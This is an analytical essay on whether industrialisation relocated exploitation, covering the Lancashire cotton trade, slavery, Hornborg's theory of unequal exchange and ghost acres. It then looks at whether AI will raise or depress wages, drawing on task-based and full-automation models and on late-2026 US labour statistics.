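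Animals are an intermediate case between workers and rivers. Suppose that an ox pulled the plough before the machine did, and that it ate a quarter of a unit of corn for each unit it helped to grow. The farm's accounts in corn would be the same as with the worker. Marx put draught animals in constant capital along with the seed, so in his theory nobody can exploit an ox. The other theories of exploitation leave this much less clear. An ox can suffer, and a farmer who works it until it is lame gains at its expense by using a creature that can't refuse. Whether this is unfair depends on whether people owe animals fairness or only kindness. Anyone who thinks people owe them fairness has reason to say that farmers exploited oxen until tractors replaced them.

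Soil, unlike an ox, can't suffer and has no life that could go better or worse for it. Some people think that land and rivers are valuable in themselves. If so, ruining them is wrong even when it harms nobody, but the wrong is more like destroying a great painting than underpaying a worker.

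## Did industrialisation move exploitation to other people and other land?

In 1860, Lancashire's 465,000 textile workers relied entirely on the labour of three million enslaved people in the American South, according to History Workshop's *Slavery, coerced labour and the development of industrial capitalism in Britain*. If British machines reduced work at home by increasing it overseas, the cotton trade is the most likely place to find the evidence. Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist at Lund University in Sweden, has based a general theory of machines partly on that trade.

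### Hornborg's argument

1. A machine saves time and space for the people who use it. A power loom makes more cloth in an hour than a handloom, and a steam engine needs no hayfield.
2. Supplying the machine with materials and its workers with food takes labour time and land somewhere else.
3. The owner can keep buying these supplies only if the machine's products sell for enough. In nineteenth-century Britain, prices allowed manufacturers to buy goods containing more labour and land than their own exports contained.
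4. Prices hide the difference, because £1,000 of cloth for £1,000 of raw cotton looks like an even exchange.
5. People therefore credit the machine's output to clever engineering, when much of it is a transfer from elsewhere.

Hornborg (2001), in *Symbolic technologies*, called this last mistake machine fetishism, extending Marx's idea that people treat money and goods as if they had powers of their own and so overlook the unequal dealings behind them.

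Many critics of trade say that poor countries are underpaid for their resources. Hornborg (2020), in *The World-System and the Earth System*, rejects this wording because it assumes that a tonne of ore has a true value above its market price. He prefers to count the hours of labour, hectares of land, joules of energy and tonnes of material that go into traded goods. These counts don't depend on any theory of value, but they can't show what a fair exchange would be.

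### The exchange of 1850

Hornborg (2006), in *Footprints in the cotton fields*, estimated the labour and land in English textile exports and in some of the goods that came back, then used exchange rates to compare them. He gives these results for 1850 in *Submitting to Objects*:

| | £1,000 of British cotton cloth | £1,000 of raw cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 4,092 hours, British | 32,619 hours, mostly by enslaved people |
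| Land | the site of a textile factory | a year's harvest from 58.6 hectares |

At an assumed 12.2 acres per ton, £1,000 bought nearly 12 tons of American cotton, and each ton took about 2,750 hours to grow and pick. On these figures, a mill owner received about eight hours of plantation work for each hour of British work.

Hornborg's figure of 4,092 hours of British labour for £1,000 of cloth looks far too low. The 331,000 people in the cotton factories in 1850 worked roughly a billion hours that year, at about 3,000 hours each. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W.A. Cole put the industry's annual output at about £46m, which implies about 21,600 hours of factory work for every £1,000 of cloth. Hornborg's figure must therefore leave out most of the work in the mills.

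The cloth also contained cotton that enslaved people had picked. If raw cotton made up a third of the price, £1,000 of cloth required about 10,900 hours of plantation work. That brings the total to about 32,500 hours, almost the same as for £1,000 of raw cotton. The exchange of land is still uneven, but less so, at three to one, because the cloth exported from Britain contained the harvest of about 20 hectares.

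This correction is rough, but it makes the eight-to-one ratio hard to defend. The trade was no fairer to the people in the fields, because the planters sold the cotton and kept the money. An even exchange of hours can therefore involve extreme exploitation, so comparing hours alone is a poor way to detect it.

### Slavery and the mills

The cotton gin, which separated the fibre from the seeds, removed one obstacle to growing more cotton, but Baptist (2019, *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*) points out that planting and picking still had to be done by hand. Enslavers in the United States met the mills' demand by taking land from Native Americans and developing new slave trades to bring workers to it. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4m in 1860.

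This is the strongest evidence that industrialisation moved exploitation elsewhere, because mechanisation itself led to more forced labour. Hand spinners could never have used so much cotton. Once mills made yarn cheap, people bought far more cloth, and planters forced more people to grow cotton.

Hornborg (2023), in *Transhistorical perspectives on commodities, fetishism, and world-systems*, suggests that machines and free trade replaced slavery as the means of exploiting people in the empire, since industrialisation and abolition happened at about the same time. In cotton, however, machines and slavery grew together for a generation. Britain freed the people enslaved in its colonies between 1834 and 1838, but by 1860 its economy depended on slave labour more than ever.

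It is harder to say whether the mills needed slavery. *Cotton and Slavery in Antebellum America*, a post on the blog Capital as Power, estimates that the price of American cotton would have had to double to attract free workers away from wheat. But the mills survived abolition. The historian Sven Beckert describes how sharecroppers, tenant farmers and peasants, many of them deep in debt, took over cotton growing after the Civil War. The United States still supplied more than half of Britain's raw cotton in 1870 and almost three quarters in 1907.

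In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) used models of the British and world economies to estimate that the Industrial Revolution would have looked much the same without the New World, because eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia could have supplied the cotton, sugar, corn and timber. If Britain had lost nearly all its overseas trade, however, income per person would have risen by about 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. Britain needed foreign suppliers, but probably not those in the New World. This makes it harder to excuse slavery there as necessary for progress.

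Slavery also made some Britons rich, and they invested at home. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2022) uses records of the compensation Parliament paid to slave owners in the 1830s. It finds that areas where more slave owners lived had less farming and were closer to cotton mills. Rich areas might have produced more slave owners, so the study used the weather at sea to separate cause from effect. Bad weather lengthened some voyages from Africa, more captives died, and the traders who lost money were less likely to stay in the business. Their home areas then had less slave wealth in 1833, for reasons unconnected with local industry.

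The study estimates that slave wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5%, and by more than 40% in the areas most involved. Output per worker grew by 44% between 1770 and 1840, so slave wealth made a real but small contribution to growth. The estimate covers only slaves that Britons owned, so it leaves out whatever the mills gained from cheap American cotton.

### Ghost acres

Before coal, almost everything people used came from plants or animals, so a small island could soon run short of land. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Britain escaped this limit partly by using land overseas, which he called "ghost acres", a term he took from the food scientist Georg Borgström. He estimated that British imports of cotton, sugar and timber in about 1830 were equivalent to the output of 25m to 30m acres, perhaps half the country's usable land. Supplying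 the same heat as Britain's coal in 1815 would have taken 21m acres of woodland.

Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, redid these sums with far more goods and found that coal was much more important. Pomeranz had compared coal in 1815 with imports in 1830, by which time coal use had nearly doubled. He had also assumed that woodland yields 1.45 tons of dry wood an acre each year, and they think 0.85 is more realistic for Britain. Their conversion for coal is:

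acres = tonnes of coal × 3.5 / tonnes of wood per acre

Britain mined about 31.4m tonnes of coal in 1832, equivalent to about 110m tonnes of wood. At yields of 0.86 to 1.22 tonnes of wood an acre each year, replacing that coal would have taken 90m to 127m acres of woodland, more than the whole area of Great Britain (59m acres). Pomeranz's higher yield gives 44m acres.

Estimates of the land behind Britain's imports depend on whether one counts the land Britain saved or the land used abroad. Pomeranz measured cotton by the pasture needed to replace it with British wool, and a ton of wool takes about twenty times as much land as a ton of cotton. This reasonably measures what Britain saved but greatly overstates the land given up elsewhere, which is what matters for the relocation claim. Brolin and Kander (2020), in *Environmental factors in trade during the great transformation*, find the same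 problem in Hornborg's figure of 7.3m acres for wheat imports in 1850. He used British yields, and the actual yields abroad give only 1.5m to 3m acres.

Theodoridis and colleagues then compared the land in Britain's net imports with the woodland equivalent of the coal it exported, either directly or as fuel used to make iron, cloth and other exports:

| Year | Land in net imports (m acres) | Woodland equivalent of coal in net exports (m acres) |
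|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 15–17 | 6–9 |
| 1849 | 20–24 | 28–39 |
| 1870 | 41–63 | 95–133 |
| 1907 | 127–187 | 254–359 |

The largest item in 1832 was potash, an alkali made from wood ash and used in soap and bleach. Settlers in North America sold it as they cleared forest for farms. Without potash, Britain would have had a surplus even in 1832.

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that Britain became a net exporter of land, but the two columns measure different things. Most of the imports came from real fields and pastures (potash is a partial exception), while the woodland in the last column is hypothetical, standing in for exported coal. The coal was useful to Britain's customers, who would otherwise have needed other fuel, but it did nothing for the peoples whose land settlers had taken. Theodoridis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about exploitation from their figures, which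 leave out labour, and say that such large flows required an empire built on colonialism and slavery.

This evidence counts against Hornborg's claim that Britain also took in more energy and materials than it sent out. Because of its coal, Britain exported far more energy than it imported. By weight, its trade was roughly balanced in 1852, with 5.1m tonnes of imports and 4.9m of exports. In 1913 it exported 102m tonnes, mostly coal, and imported 45m.

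Steam power did not start as a way of using other people's land. In *From water to steam*, Andreas Malm argues that mill owners switched to steam to gain power over workers, even though water power was not scarce. The burden of mining the coal fell on British workers, including children. Parliament did not bar boys under ten and all women and girls from working underground until 1842. Some of the exploitation that machines displaced therefore stayed within a few miles of the mill.

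### The loss of India's hand textiles

Indian spinners and weavers clothed much of Asia and exported to Europe long before Lancashire mechanised its cotton industry. According to the economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta, British cloth supplied about 4% of India's consumption in the early 1830s and 58% in the early 1880s. Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of world manufacturing fell from about 25% in 1750 to under 3% in 1880, though much of that fall came from manufacturing growing elsewhere.

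Machines were only one cause of the decline in Indian weaving. David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue that it began before British cloth arrived in quantity, when the Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more common. Grain became expensive, which raised weavers' wages and made their cloth harder to sell abroad. Clingingsmith and Williamson think British factories and cheaper shipping caused most of the decline after about 1810. British policy also contributed, since Britain taxed Indian cloth heavily early in the nineteenth century while British cloth entered India almost duty-free.

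The spinners' loss doesn't fit the relocation claim well, because work moved from India to Lancashire. Merchants no longer needed the spinners, so they were excluded rather than exploited. Cheap machine-made yarn benefited some weavers and millions of families who bought cloth. But Britain bought almost ten times as much raw cotton from India in 1870 as in 1832. India, which had exported finished cloth, was increasingly selling the fibre and leaving the better-paid stages of production to others.

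### Net flows today

Economists can trace labour and resources through the world economy using tables that record what each industry buys from every other. In *Global patterns of ecologically unequal exchange* (2021), Christian Dorninger, Hornborg and colleagues found that rich countries took in more materials, energy, land and labour than they sent out between 1990 and 2015. Rich countries earned 28 times as much as the poorest ones for each hour of labour in their exports, and 11 times as much for each tonne of raw material.

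In *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy* (2022), Jason Hickel and colleagues estimated the net flow from poor to rich countries in 2015 at 12bn tonnes of materials, 822m hectares of land, 21 exajoules of energy and 188m person-years of labour. In a later study, Hickel and others estimated the net flow of labour in 2021 at 826bn hours, equal to the work of more than 400m full-time workers at 2,000 hours a year each. They also found that workers in poorer countries earned 87% to 95% less than workers of similar skill in rich ones.

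The labour result is more convincing for the present than for 1850, because these tables count the work at every stage, including the foreign work inside a rich country's exports. But an hour in a garment factory with old machines and frequent power cuts usually produces less than an hour in a modern plant, so some of the pay gap reflects lower output. Some of it also comes from borders, because workers often can't move to where wages are high, while companies can move their factories to where wages are low. The economist Arghiri Emmanuel, who developed the theory of unequal exchange in the 1960s, thought that only the part of the flow caused by such institutional differences in income should count as unequal. Brolin and Kander agree with this distinction but say it is very hard to measure.

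### When is an uneven exchange unfair?

Ordinary trade theory also predicts uneven flows. A crowded country with little land should import goods that need a lot of land, and a country with few machines should export goods that take many hours of labour to make. Brolin and Kander therefore propose looking at the direction of flows. If land-heavy goods move from thinly to densely populated countries regardless of income, specialisation is the better explanation. If they move from poor countries to rich ones regardless of population density, the theory of unequal exchange is better supported.

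In *Studies in Earth-system economic history*, Brolin (2025) reviews studies of trade over the past two centuries and finds that flows linked to farming and forestry mostly follow the resources countries have, while flows linked to fossil fuels and minerals are better explained by differences in wealth or in how efficiently countries use resources. So land is the weakest part of Hornborg's theory as an account of unfair trade, even though it has the most striking numbers.

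Britain's net wool imports in 1907 took between 52m and 104m acres to produce, more than any other product, and much of the wool came from Australia and New Zealand. Settlers there were among the best-paid people in the world, so they were hardly victims of the trade. Aboriginal Australians and Māori lost the most, because settlers had taken their land before the wool was sold. A better wool price would not have compensated them, and the acreage figures don't measure this injustice.

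Hornborg could reply that fair prices would not fix the mechanism he describes. In his account, resources that flow into rich countries accumulate there as machines, railways and buildings, which allow those countries to attract still more resources. Higher prices would not restore a burnt tonne of coal or a ruined forest. But suppliers can build up machinery of their own, as Japan, South Korea and China did, partly with money they earned by exporting goods made with cheap labour. They grew rich in this way, so such trade does not always keep the supplier poor.

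Hornborg's theory can explain this too. One country's net import of labour must be another's net export, so Japan may have escaped only because other countries took its place. But the fact that these balances add up to zero doesn't fix the size of the imbalance or the standard of living on either side. If wages in poorer countries caught up, the hours exchanged would become more equal and nobody would need to take their place at the bottom. Countries can't all live as the richest do now, though, by importing more labour than they export.

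### How much was displacement, and how much was new output?

Cotton gives a rough answer. By Hornborg's figures, growing and picking 100 pounds of cotton took about 125 hours. Powered mules cut the time needed to spin it from more than 50,000 hours by hand to about 300. By Theodoridis and colleagues' conversion, 100 pounds of finished cloth took about a third of a tonne of coal, which a miner could dig in less than half a day. For each pound of yarn, machines therefore eliminated nearly all the spinning work and added a little mining, but left the field work unchanged.

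The figure of 50,000 hours is for fine yarn. Even if the average was only a tenth of that, spinning the 343,000 tonnes of raw cotton that Britain imported in 1849 by hand would have taken nearly 13m people working full-time, more than everyone who had a job in Britain in 1860. No transfer of labour from overseas could have provided that, and most of the cloth would not have existed without the machines. The strong form of the relocation claim, that machines only move toil around, is therefore false for cotton, the industry that ought to suit it best.

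The weak form of the claim is true, since industrialisation did lead to more exploitation elsewhere. Growing the cotton imported in 1849 took the equivalent of about 310,000 full-time workers, most of them enslaved, which was almost as many as worked in the mills. (The figure of three million for 1860 presumably includes children and people who grew food.) Hardly any of this work would have existed without mechanised spinning. It was a small fraction of the labour that the machines saved, but the enslaved workers suffered all of the harm and received almost none of the gain.

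## Would AI raise wages as earlier machines did?

Power looms ruined the handloom weavers, but British wages eventually rose overall. Economists explain both outcomes with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, such as spinning, carrying, adding up and selling. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the model to separate the effects of technology on the demand for labour. Technology displaces people from some tasks and creates new ones. It also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks machines can't do.

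The real product wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If machines cut the share from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep the wage the same. If it rises by only 5%, the wage falls by 12.5%. Economists call automation "so-so" when the machine is good enough to replace people but hardly better than they were. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) concludes that workers should hope AI is much better than they are at whatever it takes over, which is right as long as they have other tasks to move to.

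Firms don't always choose the machines that would raise output most. In *Study*, an MIT News article on research co-authored by Acemoglu, Dizikes (2026) reports that American firms since 1980 have often automated the work of people who earned a wage premium. That saves the firm money, but it adds less to output than automation aimed at productivity would. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers by automation, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

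### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, think a falling labour share has on balance been good for American wages. They assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling labour and capital doubles output), and prove that the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, people are doing tasks that plentiful machines could do better, and automating some of them raises output proportionally more than it cuts labour's share. Below that level, a further fall in the share lowers wages, which reach zero when the share does.

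Using data from the United States for 1954 to 2019 and from eleven other rich countries since 1995, they estimate that the labour share is too high in all twelve. A 1% fall in the American share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages over the period to the falling share. They warn that the result doesn't hold if the share falls because firms gain market power, and that a higher average wage can hide losses in some sectors.

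There is a bigger problem with the estimates. In the simplest version of the formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by

(labour share × ln *k*) − 1 percent

where *k* is capital per hour of work. The logarithm depends on the units. With a labour share of 62% and $180 of capital per hour, roughly what their American estimate implies, the wage rises by 2.2%. If the same capital goes in as 0.18 thousand dollars, the wage falls by 2.1%. Choosing the unit amounts to assuming how much work a dollar of capital can do in the newly automated tasks, which is the very thing in dispute. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a falling labour share as proof of falling wages, but the twelve estimates are weak evidence about AI.

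### Why there was always work left

In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines took over most of the work people then did, yet AI Frontiers notes that real income per worker is about 25 times higher and that labour still receives about two thirds of national income.

One reason is that machines lower the price of what they produce. A pound of corn costs about ten cents at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs 20 to 40 times as much, because people still drive the lorries, stock the shelves and run the shops. Spending moves towards whatever machines do badly, and demand for labour moves with it.

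The other reason is new tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940, though a new title can be a new name for old work. These jobs took time to arrive. Titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. The pace is uncertain, because another count, by Jeffrey Lin, shows new work falling from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

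Both reasons depended on machines being narrow. A power loom could not drive a train or keep accounts, so when railways needed drivers and clerks, the work went to people. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the new tasks as well. The 60% figure is good evidence that economies keep creating new tasks, but it doesn't show who would do them once machines can learn them too.

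*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income during the approach to full automation. That income depends on the share of tasks that still need people, multiplied by a term for how much AI raises their productivity in those tasks. If the share halves every decade, the productivity term has to double every decade to keep labour income steady, leaving aside growth in the rest of the economy. Productivity gains could make up for the lost tasks for a long time, but not once no tasks need people.

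### When most tasks are cheap and a few are not

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything else up "weak links". A hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to turn the patients. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the gain from automating some tasks completely, so that they cost nothing, is:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − *s*)) to the power σ / (1 − σ)

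Here *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. They use σ = 0.3, which means substitution is hard. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by less than 1%. Cognitive work, the kind someone could do remotely with a computer, is about a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

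To see what would happen to pay under the same assumptions, suppose a third of income goes to cognitive workers, a third to other workers and a third to owners of capital.

1. AI does the cognitive work for nothing. The other workers and the owners of capital split the larger GDP equally, and each group's income rises by 78%. Cognitive workers earn nothing.
2. The cognitive workers move into the remaining jobs. Until owners build more equipment, twice as many people share the same tools, and wages in those jobs can fall well below where they started. (Allen's weavers waiting for looms were in the same position.)
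3. Once there is enough equipment for everyone, the average wage is 78% higher than before AI, if the newcomers are as good at the work.

The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for the long run but much weaker for the transition. It also offers little reassurance to people who can't move to other work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three kinds of worker. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders, see their wages fall outright even as GDP rises. Wages rise in line with GDP for doctors and teachers, whom AI does not replace in the model, and faster than GDP for the people who build AI.

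Bottlenecks can also make forecasts of job losses too high. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that indices of jobs' exposure to AI overstate displacement when a job's tasks depend on one another, because automating some tasks makes the rest more valuable.

How long this lasts depends on the final few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run cases:

- **Some tasks always need people.** If the other 95% become free, output ends up about 3.6 times higher, then grows only as fast as people get better at what remains, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Labour's share of income goes to 100%.
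- **Machines learn every task.** Growth explodes, and labour's share goes to zero.
- **People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there.** Labour's share can settle near its present level, at a little over 60%.

When the model is fitted to American data since 1950, all three cases are compatible with that history, so a long record of rising wages can't show which one we are in.

### Restrepo's model of full automation

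In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens when machines can learn every task. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He makes two main assumptions: for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute (the computing capacity used to run AI) can do what a person does, though the amount may be enormous, and the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He counts the energy for robots as part of compute, so the model also covers physical work.

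He also distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which the economy could keep growing without expanding. When all work is bottleneck work, the result takes five steps:

1. Let α be the compute needed to replace an hour of some kind of work. Then the work done equals the hours people put in plus compute divided by α.
2. Multiply through by α, and an hour of human work becomes α units of compute. Call the compute that would replace everybody's work *H*, or human compute, and call the machines' compute *Q*. The economy now has one pool of resources, *Q* + *H*.
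3. With constant returns, doubling the pool doubles output. So output = *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *A* is what one more unit of compute produces.
4. In a competitive market a worker earns what the economy would lose without them. An hour's wage is therefore *A* × α, the value of the compute it saves.
5. Wages add up to *A* × *H*, so the labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Before AGI, more machines made workers more valuable because output needed both. After AGI, people and compute each add to output without needing the other, so extra compute does not raise wages.

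Suppose an economy has 100 hours of human work and two tasks, design and assembly. Output is the square root of the product of design hours and assembly hours, and one unit of compute replaces one hour of work on either task.

| | Machine compute | Output | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| AI can do both tasks | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| AI can do both tasks | 9,900 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 1% |
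| AI can do design only | 9,900 | 995 | 4.97 | 50% |

As machine compute grows from 1 to 99 times human compute, labour's share falls from 50% to 1% and the wage stays the same. In the last row, machine compute is also 99 times human compute, but only people can do assembly, and they earn ten times as much. If AI then learned assembly, output would rise fivefold and the wage would fall by 90%.

In Restrepo's model, if compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's pay falls suddenly when AI learns the last task that worker can do. If the algorithms already exist but compute is scarce, firms in the model automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly to their final level.

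For supplementary work, the formula gives an upper limit on wages. Firms might never automate some of this work, because the compute has better uses, but its wages can't rise above the cost of doing it with compute, or firms would switch to compute. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg 2026, in Fortune) presents the survival of most jobs as Restrepo's finding. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility", and in his model the people in those jobs would not share in further growth.

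The limit is a long way off on the numbers he cites. A 2023 estimate put the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. Eight billion human brains would perform about 8,000 times as many, even at his lowest figure of 10¹⁵ per brain. If compute doubled every year, computers would catch up in 13 years at that figure and in 23 years at his highest. But nobody knows whether AI needs as much computation as a brain does, and better algorithms could shorten the wait.

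### Would workers be better off than before?

Restrepo also proves that average wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would, with constant returns, earn what people earned before AGI. In a competitive economy such a move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already produce and earn at least that much. In the two-task economy the wage stays at 0.50. If assembly took twice as much compute to replace as design, everyone would work in assembly and earn 0.71.

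This promise is weaker than it sounds because the comparison is with an economy without AI or other computing. Workers today already earn more because machines do some tasks and not others. The fall from 4.97 to 0.50 would be consistent with Restrepo's proof, yet workers would lose nine tenths of their pay. In their published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, say it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers, and the table suggests their doubt is justified.

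The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If farming needs land, people in the zone without AI have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, but this helps only workers who own some of those resources. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop paying workers the full value of what they contribute.

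The case in which AI also does science is better for workers than the conclusion of Restrepo's paper implies. In that case, technology multiplies output, which raises the value of human hours along with everything else. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a measure of how quickly ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 30% a year and β were 3, wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. Workers would become rich even though labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

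Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. But *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. If compute stopped growing, people would keep the tasks that are expensive to do with AI, and their pay would hold up for longer.

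In Yango's own model, wages rise unless AI and labour are much easier to substitute for each other than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are based on machines that could do only some tasks, so they are a poor guide to full automation, where AI can replace people in every task.

### Comparative advantage

People often answer this with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economics blogger Noah Smith, gives an example. Suppose the same amount of compute can do either $1,000 of medical work or $2,000 of engineering, while an hour of a human doctor's work is worth only $200. The human still gets the doctor's job, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000.

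The example depends on compute staying scarce enough that the $2,000 engineering work doesn't run out. Smith thinks it would, because a richer society wants more of everything, which keeps raising the value of compute in its best use. In Restrepo's basic model, the supply of compute grows as fast as demand, and the value of a unit settles at *A*. People in the model still use their comparative advantage by choosing the work that saves the most compute, but their wage stops rising.

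So comparative advantage can ensure that people have something useful to do, but as Epoch AI points out, their wages could still be too low to buy food. Its essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. It argues that wages could fall because AI workers multiply faster than factories and roads, and later run up against fixed supplies of land and energy. These odds are one writer's guess, and they cover only wages, while people could also live on dividends or public payments. Smith accepts part of the argument, saying his case fails if AI and people compete for the same energy and land, and he favours limits on data centres.

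*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* suggests that the two sides disagree mostly about how cheap and capable AI will become, and very little about economics. That seems right, because Smith and Restrepo both describe a world where people still work even though AI is better at everything. They differ over whether compute will stay valuable enough to make human time worth much.

### Would people pay for people?

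Some work may need a human by definition. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch because other people are struggling to win. Restrepo doubts that much else is like this. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

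His medical example is convincing, since most patients want to get well more than they want company. The argument is weaker for teaching small children, waiting at tables or playing music, where company is part of what people pay for. Smith imagines a society so rich that people happily spend $300 on a haircut. Barbers would do well there, and so would everyone else who could have become a barber.

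A preference for human work would keep wages rising with the economy only if people kept spending a steady share of their growing incomes on it, even as AI offered more alternatives. Thompson and colleagues describe an economy in which AI can't fully replace some human tasks, yet growth continues without those tasks and the value of an extra hour of human work never rises above a fixed limit. Sport is also a poor model for mass employment, because millions of people can watch the same few players.

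The best evidence for lasting demand for human workers is that people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, as research cited by Thompson and colleagues shows. But for as long as anyone has measured this spending, people supplied most of these services because no machine could, so it is unclear from the spending whether customers wanted a person or had no other choice.

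## What do wages, jobs and profits show so far?

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate fell to 4% that month. Neither change means much by itself. The US government's monthly jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), explains that a monthly change in payrolls has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, which is more than the 92,000 by which November fell short of the forecast.

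Averages over several months are more useful than figures for a single month. American employers added 47,000 jobs a month from September to November, and 71,000 a month over 2026 so far, which is slow by recent standards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. There is no sign of that in America so far. There was also no sign of it in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where unemployment was about 5% in May and a record share of working-age people had a job, according to The Economist.

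Economists disagree about whether the slow hiring is a bad sign. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, thinks the job market is getting worse, and points out that unemployment fell in November because people stopped looking for work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks it is slowly improving. On his preferred figures, the American labour force grew by only 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before, mostly because immigration has fallen. With so few new workers, the economy doesn't need many new jobs. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, puts the underlying trend in job growth at 30,000 to 60,000 a month.

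Berger and Baker have the better case on jobs. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people of prime working age with a job should be falling, and it was steady at 80.7% in November. But if employers were short of workers, they should also be raising pay quickly, and they mostly haven't been.

### Pay, output and the labour share

The revised figures for July to September 2026 came out on 8 December in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). They cover nonfarm businesses, which make up most of the private economy, and give separate results for nonfinancial corporations. Changes over the previous year were:

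| Measure | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm businesses | +2.4% |
| Output per hour, nonfinancial corporations | +5.0% |
| Hourly compensation, nonfarm businesses | +4.2% |
| Hourly compensation after consumer price inflation | +0.7% |
| Profit per unit of output, nonfinancial corporations | +18.7% |

Compensation includes bonuses and employer contributions to pensions and health insurance. Average hourly earnings leave out benefits and irregular bonuses, so they are closer to an ordinary pay packet. Hourly earnings fell after inflation over the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. By either measure, growth in workers' purchasing power has lagged far behind growth in their output.

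Inflation explains a good deal of this. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year, and Baker mentions a surge in oil and gas prices since the start of the war. He expects real wages to grow again if there are no more wars or tariffs. People have similarly blamed high grain prices for the weak purchasing power of British workers in the early nineteenth century.

But expensive fuel can't explain the fall in labour's share of income. Between July and September, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.8%. Consumer prices rose at about 1.8%, as did the prices of everything the economy produced, judging by the difference between growth in money GDP and real GDP. The real consumption wage and the real product wage therefore both grew at about 1%, while output per hour grew at 4.9%. Changing the price index makes almost no difference in this quarter, whereas much of the apparent gap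 between wages and output in industrial Britain disappeared when Crafts changed the index.

The labour share fell to 52.7% in 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure is not comparable with the share of about 60% that economists usually give for the whole economy, because the Bureau leaves out government, which spends most of its money on staff, and counts output before deducting the wear on buildings and equipment. The share has been falling slowly since about 2000, long before chatbots, so the record low is weak evidence of an effect from AI. A sharp fall from here would be stronger evidence.

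Productivity growth isn't unusual yet either. The 4.9% rate was the highest since 2020, but the Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and such figures fluctuate. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year in 2007–2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the past year.

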